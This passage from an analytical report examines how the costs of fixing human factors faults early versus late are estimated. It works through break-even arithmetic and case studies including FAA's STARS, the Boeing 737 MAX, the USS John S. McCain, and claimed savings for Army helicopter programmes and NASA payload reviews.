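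Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction within a single product. They accept that a bad early decision about an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to reverse, but think that developers can revise its radar displays or lift controls more freely if the connections between the parts are well defined. On this view, one project can have a high ratio for its structure and a low one for most of its software.

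Early work can also keep the ratio low. Menzies and colleagues describe a missile defence system with a million lines of code, on which design changes took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that dealt with the main risks in the architecture first. A manager who saw only the low ratio might overlook this possible cause and conclude that the early work was unnecessary.

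### Where human factors faults fit in

None of these studies isolates human factors faults, and no known study tracks them separately and compares the cost of fixing them early and late. Tan and colleagues sort faults by subsystem, such as airframe, fuel or landing gear. Menzies and colleagues have a category for interface faults, but it includes both the format users see and the connections between pieces of code. NASA's aircraft figures cover only hardware. Individual projects such as the FAA's STARS show how expensive late human factors work can be, but nobody fixed the same faults early for comparison.

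The type of fault still allows an educated guess. Poor wording on a screen should have a low ratio, like the faults in the software study, until training and certification are involved. A missing sensor or a control room with too few consoles should be more like the drone faults. Many human factors faults fall in between, because the repair is easy to program but changes what operators have learned to do.

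When a company accepts a fault and adjusts its operations instead, as the drone company did, it spends almost nothing on repair, but somebody has to carry out the adjusted operations. In a control room, this might mean an extra check on every shift for twenty years, or a warning in training that an operator forgets when it is needed. A study that counts only repairs would record a low cost for such a fault. Late discovery may therefore cost more for human factors faults than the published ratios suggest, although nobody has measured how much more.

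### When early work pays for itself

Even a high ratio of late to early repair costs does not show that early work is worth the money, because that work never finds every fault. Savings claims also rely on estimated costs for late repairs that never took place, a weakness that *Rocket science and big money* criticises in one of NASA's claims.

Suppose a project has 20 faults, each costing 1 unit to fix early. An early human factors programme costs 30 units and finds half of the faults. Let *r* be the cost escalation ratio.

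- Without the programme, the project fixes all 20 faults late, at a cost of 20*r*.
- With the programme, it pays 30 units for the programme, 10 units for the early fixes and 10*r* for the remaining faults, which comes to 40 + 10*r*.

The programme pays for itself if 20*r* is greater than 40 + 10*r*, which means that *r* must be greater than 4.

| Ratio | Cost without the programme | Cost with the programme | Result |
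|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, as for requirements faults at integration test | 50 | 65 | Loses 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | Breaks even |
| 13, the average for the drones' concept-stage faults | 260 | 170 | Saves 90 |

The same programme can be a waste of money or an excellent investment, depending on which published ratio applies. Managers of a small software project and a drone programme could therefore disagree about whether early work is worth the money, and both be right about their own projects.

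More generally, the break-even ratio is 1 plus the cost of the programme divided by the number of faults it finds. If the programme finds only 5 of the 20 faults, the ratio has to exceed 7. That share is plausible, since the drone company caught only 8 of its 32 concept-stage faults before concept freeze. At a ratio of 13, the programme would still save 30 units. If it costs 10 units instead of 30 and finds half the faults, it breaks even at a ratio of 2, so a cheap round of interviews and paper mock-ups can be worthwhile even for software.

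In real projects, the ratio varies from fault to fault. Suppose 18 of the 20 faults have a ratio of 2.5, but the other two, perhaps a missing sensor and an undersized control room, have a ratio of 50. Without the programme, the project pays 145 units. If the programme finds ten faults, including both expensive ones, the total falls to 65 units, a saving of 80. If it finds ten faults but misses both expensive ones, the total rises to 160 units, 15 more than without the programme.

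Both versions of the programme find ten faults, so a report that simply counts them would make the two look equally successful.

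## What late human factors work cost in air traffic control, an airliner and a warship

A cost escalation ratio compares the cost of fixing the same fault early and late, and real programmes almost never provide both figures. They can still show how faults survive to a late stage and what they cost to deal with then. The best-documented example is a troubled American air traffic control programme that government auditors followed for years.

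### A schedule with no time for human factors

The FAA bought the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS) for 172 facilities whose controllers direct aircraft near airports. An earlier attempt to replace their equipment, part of the Advanced Automation System, had failed in 1994, and the old displays were wearing out. To save time, the FAA chose a system that Raytheon had developed for controllers in other countries and planned to change it very little. Engineers estimated that development and testing would take 32 months, but the FAA allowed 25 so that the first site could open in December 1998.

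According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), the FAA wrote in its human factors plan of February 1995 that the schedule "does not provide time for any human factors design development". It also accepted that a commercial product might not suit its users. The FAA's purchasing policy required human factors evaluations, and the agency warned in guidance from the same year that skimping on them early would cost more later.

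At the start, a member of the controllers' union led the group that wrote the requirements, and controllers and maintenance technicians helped to choose Raytheon. The FAA signed the contract in September 1996 but did not have controllers from a range of facilities try the system until October 1997, when development was nearly complete. It had planned a human factors evaluation of the original design but never carried it out. Its specialists had evaluated only the maintenance workstation, where they found 89 problems.

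Controllers complained that STARS presented information in windows like those on a personal computer, which were opaque and could hide an aircraft. They had to look down to adjust the brightness, which took four keystrokes and a trackball, whereas on the old equipment they could turn a knob while watching the traffic. They also complained that STARS showed where an aircraft had been with widely spaced dots instead of the tail drawn by the old display. Technicians found that the main system signalled faults with colours and flashing images, while the backup used only colours.

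Another complaint shows why involving controllers in writing the requirements was not enough. The contract called for a shelf with room for the keyboard and two pads of paper. Raytheon's workstation had room for them only if the controller moved the keyboard and trackball to an awkward position. Anyone who tried to take notes at a cardboard mock-up would probably have noticed the problem.

In 1997 the FAA, the unions and Raytheon formed a team that listed 98 changes for controllers and 52 for technicians, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2004). Many of the changes sound small, but the display software was closely tied to the software that calculated aircraft positions. The FAA had Raytheon separate the two so that the display would be easier to change, according to GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002). Raytheon had originally expected to write 119,000 lines of new code for STARS,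 but by February 1999 the estimate was 370,000, though some of that code was for other new requirements, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (1999).

### From $940 million to $1.69 billion

In 1999 the FAA dropped its plan to buy a nearly finished product and began a multi-year software development programme. Officials expected the redesign to add almost $500 million to the cost and three years to the schedule. Later estimates are hard to compare because the number of sites kept changing.

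| Date of estimate | Cost | FAA sites | First site due | Last site due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | $940 million | 172 | 1998 | 2005 |
| October 1999 | $1.40 billion | 188 | 2002 | 2008 |
| March 2002, approved by FAA executives | $1.33 billion | 74 | 2002 | 2005 |
| March 2002, from the programme office | $1.69 billion | All terminal sites | 2002 | 2012, as of 2003 |
| April 2004 | $1.46 billion | 50 | 2003 | 2008 |

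The $1.69 billion figure comes from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Needs to Reevaluate STARS Costs and Consider Other Alternatives* (2003), which explains why it was optimistic. Officials had subtracted $281 million in expected savings from $1.97 billion, but more than half of these "savings" were costs moved to another budget.

The estimated cost per site rose from about $5.5 million in 1996 to about $29 million in 2004. Much of the rise comes from spreading the development cost over fewer sites, so the ratio of the two figures does not measure cost escalation.

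### How much came from leaving users out?

FAA officials told GAO that leaving controllers and technicians out of the design phase had forced the agency to change its strategy, which contributed to the extra $500 million and three years. The $500 million is not purely the cost of ignoring users, because the same GAO report also attributes it to the compressed schedule, and the new strategy paid for functions that were not in the 1996 plan.

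Auditors published several smaller sums that relate more directly to users' concerns:

| Sum | What it covers | How the FAA or its auditors obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Making the opaque windows transparent | An estimate for the software work, which would also take two months |
| Over $46 million | Human factors changes to an early version of the displays | Money the FAA had committed by January 1999 |
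| $90.5 million | Interim equipment for sites that were waiting for STARS | FAA documents |
| Over $190 million | Changes to the interface across the programme | A forecast from September 1998 |
| Almost $500 million | The whole 1999 redesign, including new functions | A forecast from 1999 |
| $750 million | All growth between 1996 and 2002 | The difference between two estimates |

These sums overlap, so they can't be added together. The $190 million is probably the best single estimate of what it would cost to address the users' concerns. It was about two-thirds of the extra $293.9 million that the FAA said it might need in 1998, and a fifth of the original budget. But it was a forecast, and the Office of Inspector General expected the total to rise. Some of these changes would have cost money even if the FAA had asked for them in 1996, so an accurate figure would still overstate the cost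 of the delay.

Other causes had little to do with users. The programme office had never asked for an independent audit of Raytheon's bills, which had reached $688 million by May 2003, and could not explain why they were $41 million higher than its own record of spending. An internal FAA review found that cost estimates had been unrealistically low or missing, and the Office of Inspector General blamed poor estimating for much of the trouble. STARS still lacked at least 50 functions that controllers already had in Common ARTS, a system the FAA had installed at many sites in the meantime.

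Buying off the shelf is harder to classify because it limited what human factors specialists could change, but was also a commercial gamble that a system built for other countries' traffic would suit American airports. Even if the FAA had evaluated the product with controllers before signing and found the mismatch early, it might still have had to pay for much of the new software.

The FAA then agreed to resolve users' concerns without setting what the auditors called exit criteria, a rule for deciding which changes were necessary and when to stop. When controllers checked Raytheon's work in December 1998, they found that 7 of their 98 concerns remained, and they raised 10 new ones. Meanwhile, the Defense Department had accepted STARS with very few of the changes, and the FAA had installed hundreds of other colour displays without knobs at six large sites. Some of the requests may therefore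 have reflected what controllers were used to, although their concern about windows hiding aircraft was not just a matter of habit.

### A sister programme with a formal process

During the same period, the FAA was replacing the displays at the 20 centres that control aircraft between airports, under a programme called Display System Replacement (DSR). In 1996 it signed two agreements on the programme with the controllers' union. One provided for a national representative and a controller in each region to take part in testing and deployment. The other required the FAA to study how the equipment would affect controllers' work and to evaluate the interface scientifically. A working group that included the regional controllers then settled any issues for the whole country.

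Controllers found many problems with DSR too, but the FAA had a way to decide how to handle them. In March 1999 the programme was on schedule to have all 20 sites operating by May 2000, and the Office of Inspector General thought the agreements had sped up deployment. On STARS, the union's representatives had only an advisory role after the contract was signed, and they had no formal agreement until September 1997.

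The comparison also favours DSR because much of its software came from the Advanced Automation System. Its developers therefore had less to write, and the FAA had already paid for some of the work under a different programme. The agreements may have helped a great deal, but the two programmes differed in so many ways that nobody can tell how much by comparing them.

A third FAA programme, the ASDE-X system for tracking aircraft and vehicles on the ground at airports, involved controllers and technicians from the concept stage. GAO reported that the first site opened only five months late and that the estimated cost rose from $424 million to $510 million. It gave part of the credit to early involvement and part to managers' technical expertise. The 20 per cent increase was much smaller than that of STARS, but it shows that early involvement does not guarantee a programme will keep to its budget.

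### The 737 MAX and the missing alarms

Engineers tested how Boeing 737 MAX pilots would react to a failure but left out most of the alarms that would accompany it.

The aircraft has larger engines than the previous model, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for fast flight, then extended it to lower speeds and revised it again in March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft. AVweb's *MCAS Certification Flawed* reports that MCAS could originally move the tail up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but that after flight tests it could move it 2.5 degrees, about half the tail's total travel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), by international regulators, described this as a change from a "relatively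 benign system" to "a much more aggressive" one.

MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down. The pilot could correct this with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS would push it down again five seconds later.

#### What Boeing assumed and tested

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond. They would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the controls and correct the tail's position. If the tail kept moving, they would follow an existing procedure and switch off its electric motor. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

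To test how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, Boeing put them in a simulator and moved the tail as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor failure that might set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, the false reading would also shake the control column and trigger airspeed and altitude warnings, so a crew would have several problems to diagnose at once instead of the one that pilots faced in the simulator. Boeing had pilots try the failure again after the 2016 revision and kept the failure's hazard rating at "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

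A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false sensor reading had triggered MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it until the last few times. On the same aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor after some trial and error, and landed safely. So a crew could respond as Boeing had assumed, but not reliably enough for a safety case to depend on it.

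The extension of MCAS was also poorly communicated during certification. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS. Boeing was also trying to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and the training the FAA required did not cover how to respond to MCAS. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* adds that Boeing left key assumptions about pilots' reactions out of the safety assessment it sent to the FAA. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, but few others at the agency did.

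The MAX therefore differs from STARS as a case of late human factors work. Boeing had considered how pilots would react and had test results. If a readiness checklist had included the question of whether pilots had tried the failure in a simulator, a project team could have answered yes. An assessor would have had to ask what else the pilots saw and heard during the test.

Human factors was one of several problems. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, also blames technical flaws, production pressure, Boeing's management and weak FAA oversight. An engineer did not need to observe pilots to see the danger of relying on one sensor.

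#### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alarms that might accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, rules requiring those methods, and systems that show a crew what to do first when several alarms go off. HeraldNet's *Safety board* also reports a suggestion that tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

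FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. However, staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

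Congress changed the law in December 2020 to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots, including the ways it can fail. In 2024 the FAA revised its rules on safety assessments for airliners. The revision mainly covers equipment failures, especially hidden ones, whereas the NTSB's main concern was how people respond to failures.

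Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion. Comparing this figure with the price of a few more hours in a simulator would not be meaningful, because it includes compensation to airlines and the cost of disrupted production. The comparison also assumes that the extra hours would have revealed the problem and persuaded Boeing to redesign MCAS.

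### The touch screens on USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the American destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The ship's steering was working, but for about three minutes the crew did not know who controlled it.

The destroyer had touch-screen controls for steering and speed. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both and ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. The controls were in a backup mode that let one station take over without the other's agreement, and the crew accidentally moved the steering to the second sailor's station as well. The helmsman then reported that the ship had lost steering.

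The captain ordered the ship to slow down, but the throttles for its two propeller shafts were not linked on the screen, so the sailor slowed only one shaft. This turned the ship further towards the tanker. With a pair of physical levers, the sailor could have felt or seen that one was further forward than the other.

In its 2019 report on the collision, the NTSB identified poor Navy oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures, as the probable cause. It listed the backup mode as a contributing factor and found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. Some of the sailors on watch were on loan from a ship with different controls. In its own 2017 account, the Navy placed more weight on complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures. Both accounts can be right, because confusing controls are most dangerous when the people using them have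 not learned how they work.

The NTSB recommended that the Navy follow an established human engineering standard when it modernised such controls. In August 2019 Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw naval shipbuilding programmes, announced that the Navy would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touch screens. The Navy had asked crews what they wanted, and this was their most common request. It planned to begin the work in 2020, after developing and testing the new hardware and software.

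No total cost for the new throttles appears to have been published, so a cost escalation ratio can't be calculated. The NTSB estimated the damage to the destroyer at more than $100 million, but that is the cost of an accident with several causes.

### What failures can and cannot show

STARS, the MAX and the McCain are well documented because they went wrong. Auditors and accident investigators had the authority to obtain records and question the people involved, and no one investigates a working display that way. The cases are therefore good evidence of how design and testing fail to catch a fault. They show that a workstation can meet its written requirement and still be awkward to use, and that a simulator test can miss a problem because it leaves out the complications of real operation.

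These three cases are poor evidence of how often late human factors work leads to failure. Suppose that 80 out of 100 projects leave the work late, 20 start it early, and half of each group fail. A researcher who studied only the 50 failures would find that 80 per cent of them had left the work late. This would look like strong evidence against delay, even though the failure rate was the same in both groups. The researcher would have to study the successful projects as well to discover this.

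GAO's *National Airspace System* (2005) comes closer to such a comparison. GAO reviewed 16 major FAA programmes and found that 13 had missed their original targets for cost, schedule or performance. Too little involvement of users and other stakeholders contributed to the misses in four of the 13, including STARS. Funding below plan contributed in eight, growing requirements or unplanned work in seven, and underestimated software in three. Some programmes had more than one of these causes.

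By this count, leaving users out was a problem, but not the most common one. The categories overlap, though, because users who see a design late may ask for changes that then count as unplanned work. GAO also identified causes only for programmes that had missed their targets, so the count does not show how many neglected their users and still met their targets. GAO chose the 16 because they were the most expensive programmes that met certain conditions, including having been discussed in earlier audit reports, so they were not a random sample.

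Even a single failure can allow a partial comparison, because other people often used the same design without disaster. Military controllers worked with STARS largely as Raytheon delivered it, one Lion Air crew landed an aircraft with the fault that destroyed it the next day, and other destroyers sailed with the same kind of touch screen. These designs made serious mistakes more likely but not inevitable. To estimate how much more likely, investigators would need records of ordinary shifts, flights and voyages, including the mistakes that people corrected in time.

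## How the savings claimed for early human factors work were calculated

Advocates of early human factors work have success stories to set beside failures such as STARS, and these come with figures. Some of the most quoted are from a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Booher (1997), in *Human Factors Integration*, gave the following returns for three Army programmes:

| Programme | Cost avoided | Spent on human factors | Ratio | Period |
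|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.29 billion | $74.9 million | 43.9 to 1 | 20 years |
| Apache Longbow helicopter | $268.8 million | $12.3 million | 21.8 to 1 | 20 years |
| Fox reconnaissance vehicle | $2 million to $4 million | $60,000 | 33 to 1 | 1 year |

These sums are estimates of cost avoidance, the money the Army would have spent if a design had not changed. They are not measured spending, although Booher puts them in a column headed "Cost savings".

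### The Comanche helicopter

The Comanche was to be a scout and light attack helicopter, and the Army applied MANPRINT to it from the beginning. When the Army chose a contractor, MANPRINT counted for 17.5 per cent of the marks. The winners, Boeing and Sikorsky, later credited MANPRINT with 500 design improvements. For example, human factors and logistics specialists objected to a rotor blade that met the Army's specification but was awkward to maintain and transport. Redesigning it took 395 hours of work and probably cost less than $50,000. Analysts estimated that the new blade would avoid about $150 million in costs over the life of the fleet.

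The $3.29 billion comes from a 1995 study by Minninger, Skonieczny and Yawn, who drew on five years of records from the contractor and the Army's programme office. They compared the Comanche with the two helicopters it was meant to replace, the Kiowa and the Cobra, assuming that old and new aircraft would fly equally often. They used an Army cost model to estimate each fleet's personnel costs from its maintenance hours, number of specialist trades and training needs, and counted the difference as the cost avoided. They estimated the safety savings separately, from accident records.

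| Category | Cost avoided | Share of the old fleet's cost | Implied cost of the old fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manpower | $2.67 billion | 32.1% | $8.3 billion |
| Personnel and training | $0.44 billion | 33.1% | $1.3 billion |
| Safety, health and survivability | $0.18 billion | 14.5% | $1.2 billion |

The main weakness is that the study compared the new Comanche helicopter with older helicopters, rather than with a Comanche designed without early human factors work. A newer helicopter would probably save money for other reasons too, so it would be wrong to credit the whole saving to human factors work. Booher concedes that the analysts could not always separate the effect of human factors work from that of logistics and reliability engineering, but still attributes all $3.29 billion to human factors integration.

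#### Maintenance and crew

Manpower makes up 81 per cent of the total, so the estimate depends heavily on maintenance. For the old helicopters, the analysts used the maintenance hours listed in an Army regulation. The Comanche was not in service, so they used the Army's requirement, which was a target.

There was already reason to doubt this target. GAO's *Comanche Helicopter* (1992) gives it as 2.6 hours of maintenance per flying hour, compared with 3.49 for the Kiowa and 10.22 for the Cobra. Pentagon cost analysts expected 9.0 hours. They estimated this from how maintenance rose with the weight of electronics in other Army helicopters, then took off 30 per cent for better technology. The Apache, which was about as complex as the Comanche, needed around 15 hours.

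At 2.6 hours, the Comanche would need less maintenance than either of its predecessors. At 9.0 hours, it would need less than the mix of helicopters it replaced only if Cobras had done more than about 82 per cent of the flying. GAO concluded that savings on operation and support were "not likely to be realized", and found that the Army had no documents to support its claim of a 20 per cent saving.

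The calculated savings also depend on the assumption of equal flying hours. In wartime the Army planned to fly each Comanche for 2,200 hours a year, compared with 816 for a Kiowa. Even if the Comanche met its maintenance target, each one would then need 5,720 hours of maintenance a year, twice as many as a Kiowa. Assuming equal flying hours is a fair way to compare two machines that do the same work, but not to predict what the Army would have spent.

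Early human factors work also raised one of the costs. The Army had originally wanted the Comanche to have a single pilot. A workload model predicted that one pilot, even with automation, would have too much to do at ten points in the planned missions, while a crew of two would cope throughout. The Army added a second seat, which required more flight crew and, by one estimate, 12 per cent more maintenance support, so a calculation that counted only money would show a loss. This is still probably the best example of early human factors work on the Comanche, because the analysts found the problem while the Army could still change the basic design.

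#### Ninety-one deaths

To estimate the deaths avoided, analysts reviewed nine years of accidents and counted the deaths that a better design could have prevented. They found 26 in Cobras and 39 in Kiowas, a total of 65. Scaling this up from nine years to 20 would give 144. Booher reports 91 (37 for the Cobra and 54 for the Kiowa) but does not show how the analysts got from 65 to 91. They may have allowed for a smaller fleet, or for accidents that the new features would not prevent.

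These features included a second pilot, a warning of nearby ground, an enclosed tail rotor and engines that could run for 20 minutes after losing their oil. They could plausibly save lives, but several were improvements that aircraft engineers might have made anyway. Booher does not mention allowing for new kinds of accidents in a more complicated helicopter. The projection appears in the report's summary in the past tense, as "91 lives saved".

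#### What the Army spent

The size of the investment is also uncertain. Booher itemises $26.9 million of planned spending from 1997 to 2006, which gives a ratio of 122 to 1, but notes that this sum omits the design stage and that the true ratio would "probably" still be about 40. The summary table uses $74.9 million without a breakdown. Booher also says that an ordinary programme would have spent nearly as much on the same disciplines separately. If so, integrating them cost the Army very little extra, and the ratio does not measure the return on integration.

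Even if human factors work deserved only a tenth of the credit, the return would still be more than 4 to 1. This is a good reply to the problem of shared credit, but it assumes that the maintenance savings would have appeared.

#### Cancellation

No Comanche entered service, so the Army saved none of the $3.29 billion and never found out whether the estimate was right. Rhem's *Army Leaders Recommend Canceling Comanche Helicopter Program* (2004) reports that Army leaders recommended cancelling the helicopter in February 2004 because a review had found that upgrading and replacing other helicopters was more urgent. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* confirms that the programme ended that year and that the Army planned to move $14.6 billion of its funding to other aviation projects. Production was not due to begin until June 2005, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (2001).

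The cancellation does not prove that the estimate was wrong, and the Army did not blame human factors for it. But early work pays back only if the project goes ahead, and the ratio of 43.9 to 1 does not include the risk of cancellation. If the analysts had assumed a one-in-three chance of cancellation, the expected saving would have fallen to about $2.2 billion.

The projection was meanwhile being presented as a success. *Army's MANPRINT Puts Humans on Par With Technology* (Garamone, 1998), an article from the Defense Department's news service, cited the Comanche, then still in test flights, to support its statement that the Army "has demonstrated" savings of billions. The U.S. Army's web page *The MANPRINT Program*, archived in 2017, still used the Comanche's engine as its example of the benefits and did not mention that the helicopter had been cancelled.

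### The Apache's two totals

Booher gives two figures for the costs avoided through human factors work on the Apache Longbow, an upgrade of a helicopter already in service. The figure is at least $16.8 million in the introduction but $268.8 million in the summary table.

The smaller figure comes from a 1994 study by the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. Its human factors team had recorded 161 problems and resolved 86, of which 80 seemed suitable for a cost estimate. The study estimated savings for five of these:

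| Problem | Cost of the fix | Cost avoided over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| A fairing that could direct loose objects into an engine | About $10,000 | Over $10 million |
| No proper platform for mechanics working on the rotor head | $568,000 | $4.6 million |
| Brackets that interfered with a seat designed to collapse in a crash | Under $10,000 | $2.6 million |
| A pin that mechanics could reach only by removing two other parts | $8,000 | $300,000 |
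| Fasteners that faced the wrong way | $4,000 | $76,000 |

The five sums add up to about $17.6 million, slightly more than the smaller total of $16.8 million. Booher got the larger total by multiplying $16.8 million by 16, because the team found 80 problems and 80 divided by five is 16. This assumes that the five were typical. Booher describes them in one place as covering a wide range, but in a chart in the same report they are labelled "high payoff". Most of their value comes from the fairing, so multiplying by 16 assumes that the team also found 15 other faults as expensive as that one.

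If the other 75 problems were each worth as much as the pin, the total would be about $39 million and the ratio about 10 to 1. If they were worth nothing, the five would still return $16.8 million on $3.3 million, or about 5 to 1, which is a much safer figure to quote than 21.8.

The five estimates also depend on assumptions. The rotor head estimate assumes that mechanics would climb up more than 92,000 times over the life of the fleet and break an expensive part on 2 per cent of those climbs. If the rate were 0.2 per cent, the platform would cost more than the parts it protected, although it might still prevent injuries.

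### The Fox and the value of late work

The Fox is a vehicle that detects nuclear, biological and chemical contamination. The Army wanted to give it new equipment and cut its crew from four to three. The team responsible for testing expected that automation would keep the workload manageable, but evaluators judged the upgraded vehicle "unsuitable and ineffective" after its operational test.

The programme then asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. Specialists used computer models of the human body to combine two workstations into one. A second model, which estimated the time and workload of each task, predicted that the new layout would shorten a mission by 22 minutes, or 12 per cent. These predictions allowed the Army to limit its field test to two or three weeks. The analyses took four months and cost $60,000, and Booher estimates that they saved the programme $2 million to $4 million.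 The ratio of 33 is based on the lower figure; the higher one would give 67.

This example is more convincing than the Comanche example because the money was in the current budget and the manager could see it. It also shows that human factors work can save money even after a design has failed. Earlier work might have prevented the failure, but this example can't show whether it would have saved more.

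It is less clear what would have happened without the specialists. The programme was close to cancellation and did not have enough money left for a conventional redesign and a full retest. If the Army would otherwise have cancelled it, the $2 million to $4 million would never have been spent, and the specialists saved the vehicle rather than that money. The $60,000 also appears to cover only the analysis, not the cost of building the new workstation.

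### NASA's payload exceptions

A smaller estimate from NASA is easier to check. Scientists who send an experiment to the International Space Station must meet about 125 human factors requirements, such as a minimum distance between switches. If an experiment doesn't meet one, its developers must ask a review board for an exception. About two-thirds of all requests for exceptions concerned human factors, so in 2003 NASA set up a team to examine designs early and suggest changes. If a requirement was still impractical, the team could consult the astronauts' office and approve the design itself, provided the equipment was usable.

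Carr and Ellenberger, in *Using Life-cycle Human Factors Engineering to Avoid $2.4 Million in Costs*, calculated the saving from the team's records. An exception had typically taken 1.67 to 2.2 months of one person's work, or roughly $15,000 to $20,000 at 160 hours a month and $56 an hour. The team dealt with 160 violations over four years, so NASA avoided at least 160 × $15,000 = $2.4 million.

Every step of the calculation is visible, and the estimate covers work that NASA had paid for many times before. However, it mostly measures the value of skipping the review board. The 160 designs still broke a requirement, and the team's authority to accept them saved the paperwork. A board that delegated minor decisions might have saved much of the same money.

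Carr and Ellenberger say the benefit exceeded the team's salaries and travel but do not give those costs, so the net saving is unknown. On the other hand, they do not count the violations that early advice prevented altogether, the benefit most important to the case for starting early. Almost all developers chose to use the team when they could have kept the old process, which suggests they found it worthwhile.

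### Two hundred and fifty case studies

The most recent broad compilation is *Giving your business the human factors edge* (2022), a booklet for company directors from the International Ergonomics Association, a federation of ergonomics societies. It uses Goggins and colleagues' 2008 review of 250 case studies, in which benefits averaged 18.7 times costs and the average payback period was 0.7 years.

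Most of the examples in the booklet are changes to existing workplaces. At a furniture factory, for instance, staff had suffered 19 reportable injuries in two years. Specialists introduced conveyors, job rotation and training, and by the third year there were no reportable injuries. The company gained £9.51 for every £1 it spent. This is good evidence that some human factors work pays, but the factory was already operating, so the example has little bearing on when to do such work on a new system.

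The range is suspicious too. The lowest ratio in the booklet is 2.5 to 1, and even the worst result on every other measure, including productivity, errors and absenteeism, is an improvement. If companies had published the results of all their projects, at least a few of those projects would have shown a loss. The average of 18.7 is best read as the average for successful projects.

### Who chose the cases and did the sums

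For the four programme estimates, analysts compared the design with an older machine, an imagined future or, in NASA's case, a previous procedure. None of them compared it with a similar project that had no early human factors work.

The analysts also tended to have a stake in the result. Minninger, the Comanche study's lead author, had been the programme's assistant manager for MANPRINT, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army manpower estimate expert brings Human Systems Integration, veteran knowledge*. Booher had directed the Army's MANPRINT office. McDonnell Douglas assessed its own team, and Carr and Ellenberger worked for a NASA contractor and for NASA. Insiders may be the only people with access to the records, and some of their choices were cautious, such as NASA's use of the lower cost per exception. But the two choices that mattered most, the baseline for the Comanche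 and the multiplication by 16 for the Apache, raised the totals.

Booher set out to document successes and picked four programmes, only three of which had cost figures. *An Annotated Bibliography of MANPRINT-Related Assessments and Evaluations* (Middlebrooks, 2010) lists 583 assessments that the Army made between 1953 and 2009. Three programmes are clearly a small and unrepresentative selection, even though many of these assessments came after Booher's report and several may concern the same system. An agency deciding whether early work reaches its break-even ratio needs the average saving across all its projects, including those where the specialists found nothing important.

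### How the defenders reply

Supporters of human factors work argue that this standard is unfair to prevention. If a clearer display prevents a crash, or correcting a drawing avoids a redesign, the savings are invisible, and a manager who counts only visible savings will undervalue both improvements.

The National Academies report that specialists at a workshop on the value of human factors work concluded that it is fairly easy to estimate the cost of a plane crash or nuclear accident, but hard to tell how much human factors work helped prevent one. According to the National Academies' *Lessons from the Workshop*, experts disagree about how precisely such savings can be calculated and how much weight to give them. Participants still recommended success stories as evidence, and spent more time on successes than on obstacles.

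The defenders are right that no one can observe the accidents a single project avoided. Booher also points out that the Army invested in human factors mainly to get a helicopter that its soldiers could fly and maintain safely, not to save money. But these are reasons to give a wide range or no figure, not a precise ratio such as 43.9 to 1. Evaluators can also observe many of the steps between a better design and a prevented accident, including operators' errors, maintenance hours and the number of changes after design freeze.

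### A study that would do better

An agency that runs dozens of similar upgrades could compare them directly by offering a funded package of early human factors work to a random half of the projects. The rest would follow their usual practice, including all compulsory safety work. The agency would publish the measures it planned to use before starting. Each team would log its human factors hours and every design change after the freeze. Assessors who did not know which projects had received the package would then decide which changes were due to human factors.

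The agency would follow the systems for several years in service and count cancelled projects in their original group. Otherwise, the results would leave out programmes like the Comanche, along with their costs.

Total cost would be a poor main measure because many things besides early human factors work affect it. If cost overruns have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and early work reduces the average overrun by 10 points, the usual formula gives about 141 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the reduction were 20 points, the agency would need about 35 in each group. A smaller study might be enough to detect an effect on changes after the freeze that assessors attribute to human factors, because unrelated causes should affect these less.

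An agency that could not randomise could still check its forecasts. Analysts would record each predicted saving and its assumptions before the system entered service, and someone else would compare them with the records a few years later. When Booher wrote, the first Apache Longbows were due to reach Army units in 1998. The Army could then have counted how often mechanics climbed to the rotor head and compared that count with the predicted 92,000.

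## Does involving users improve the result?

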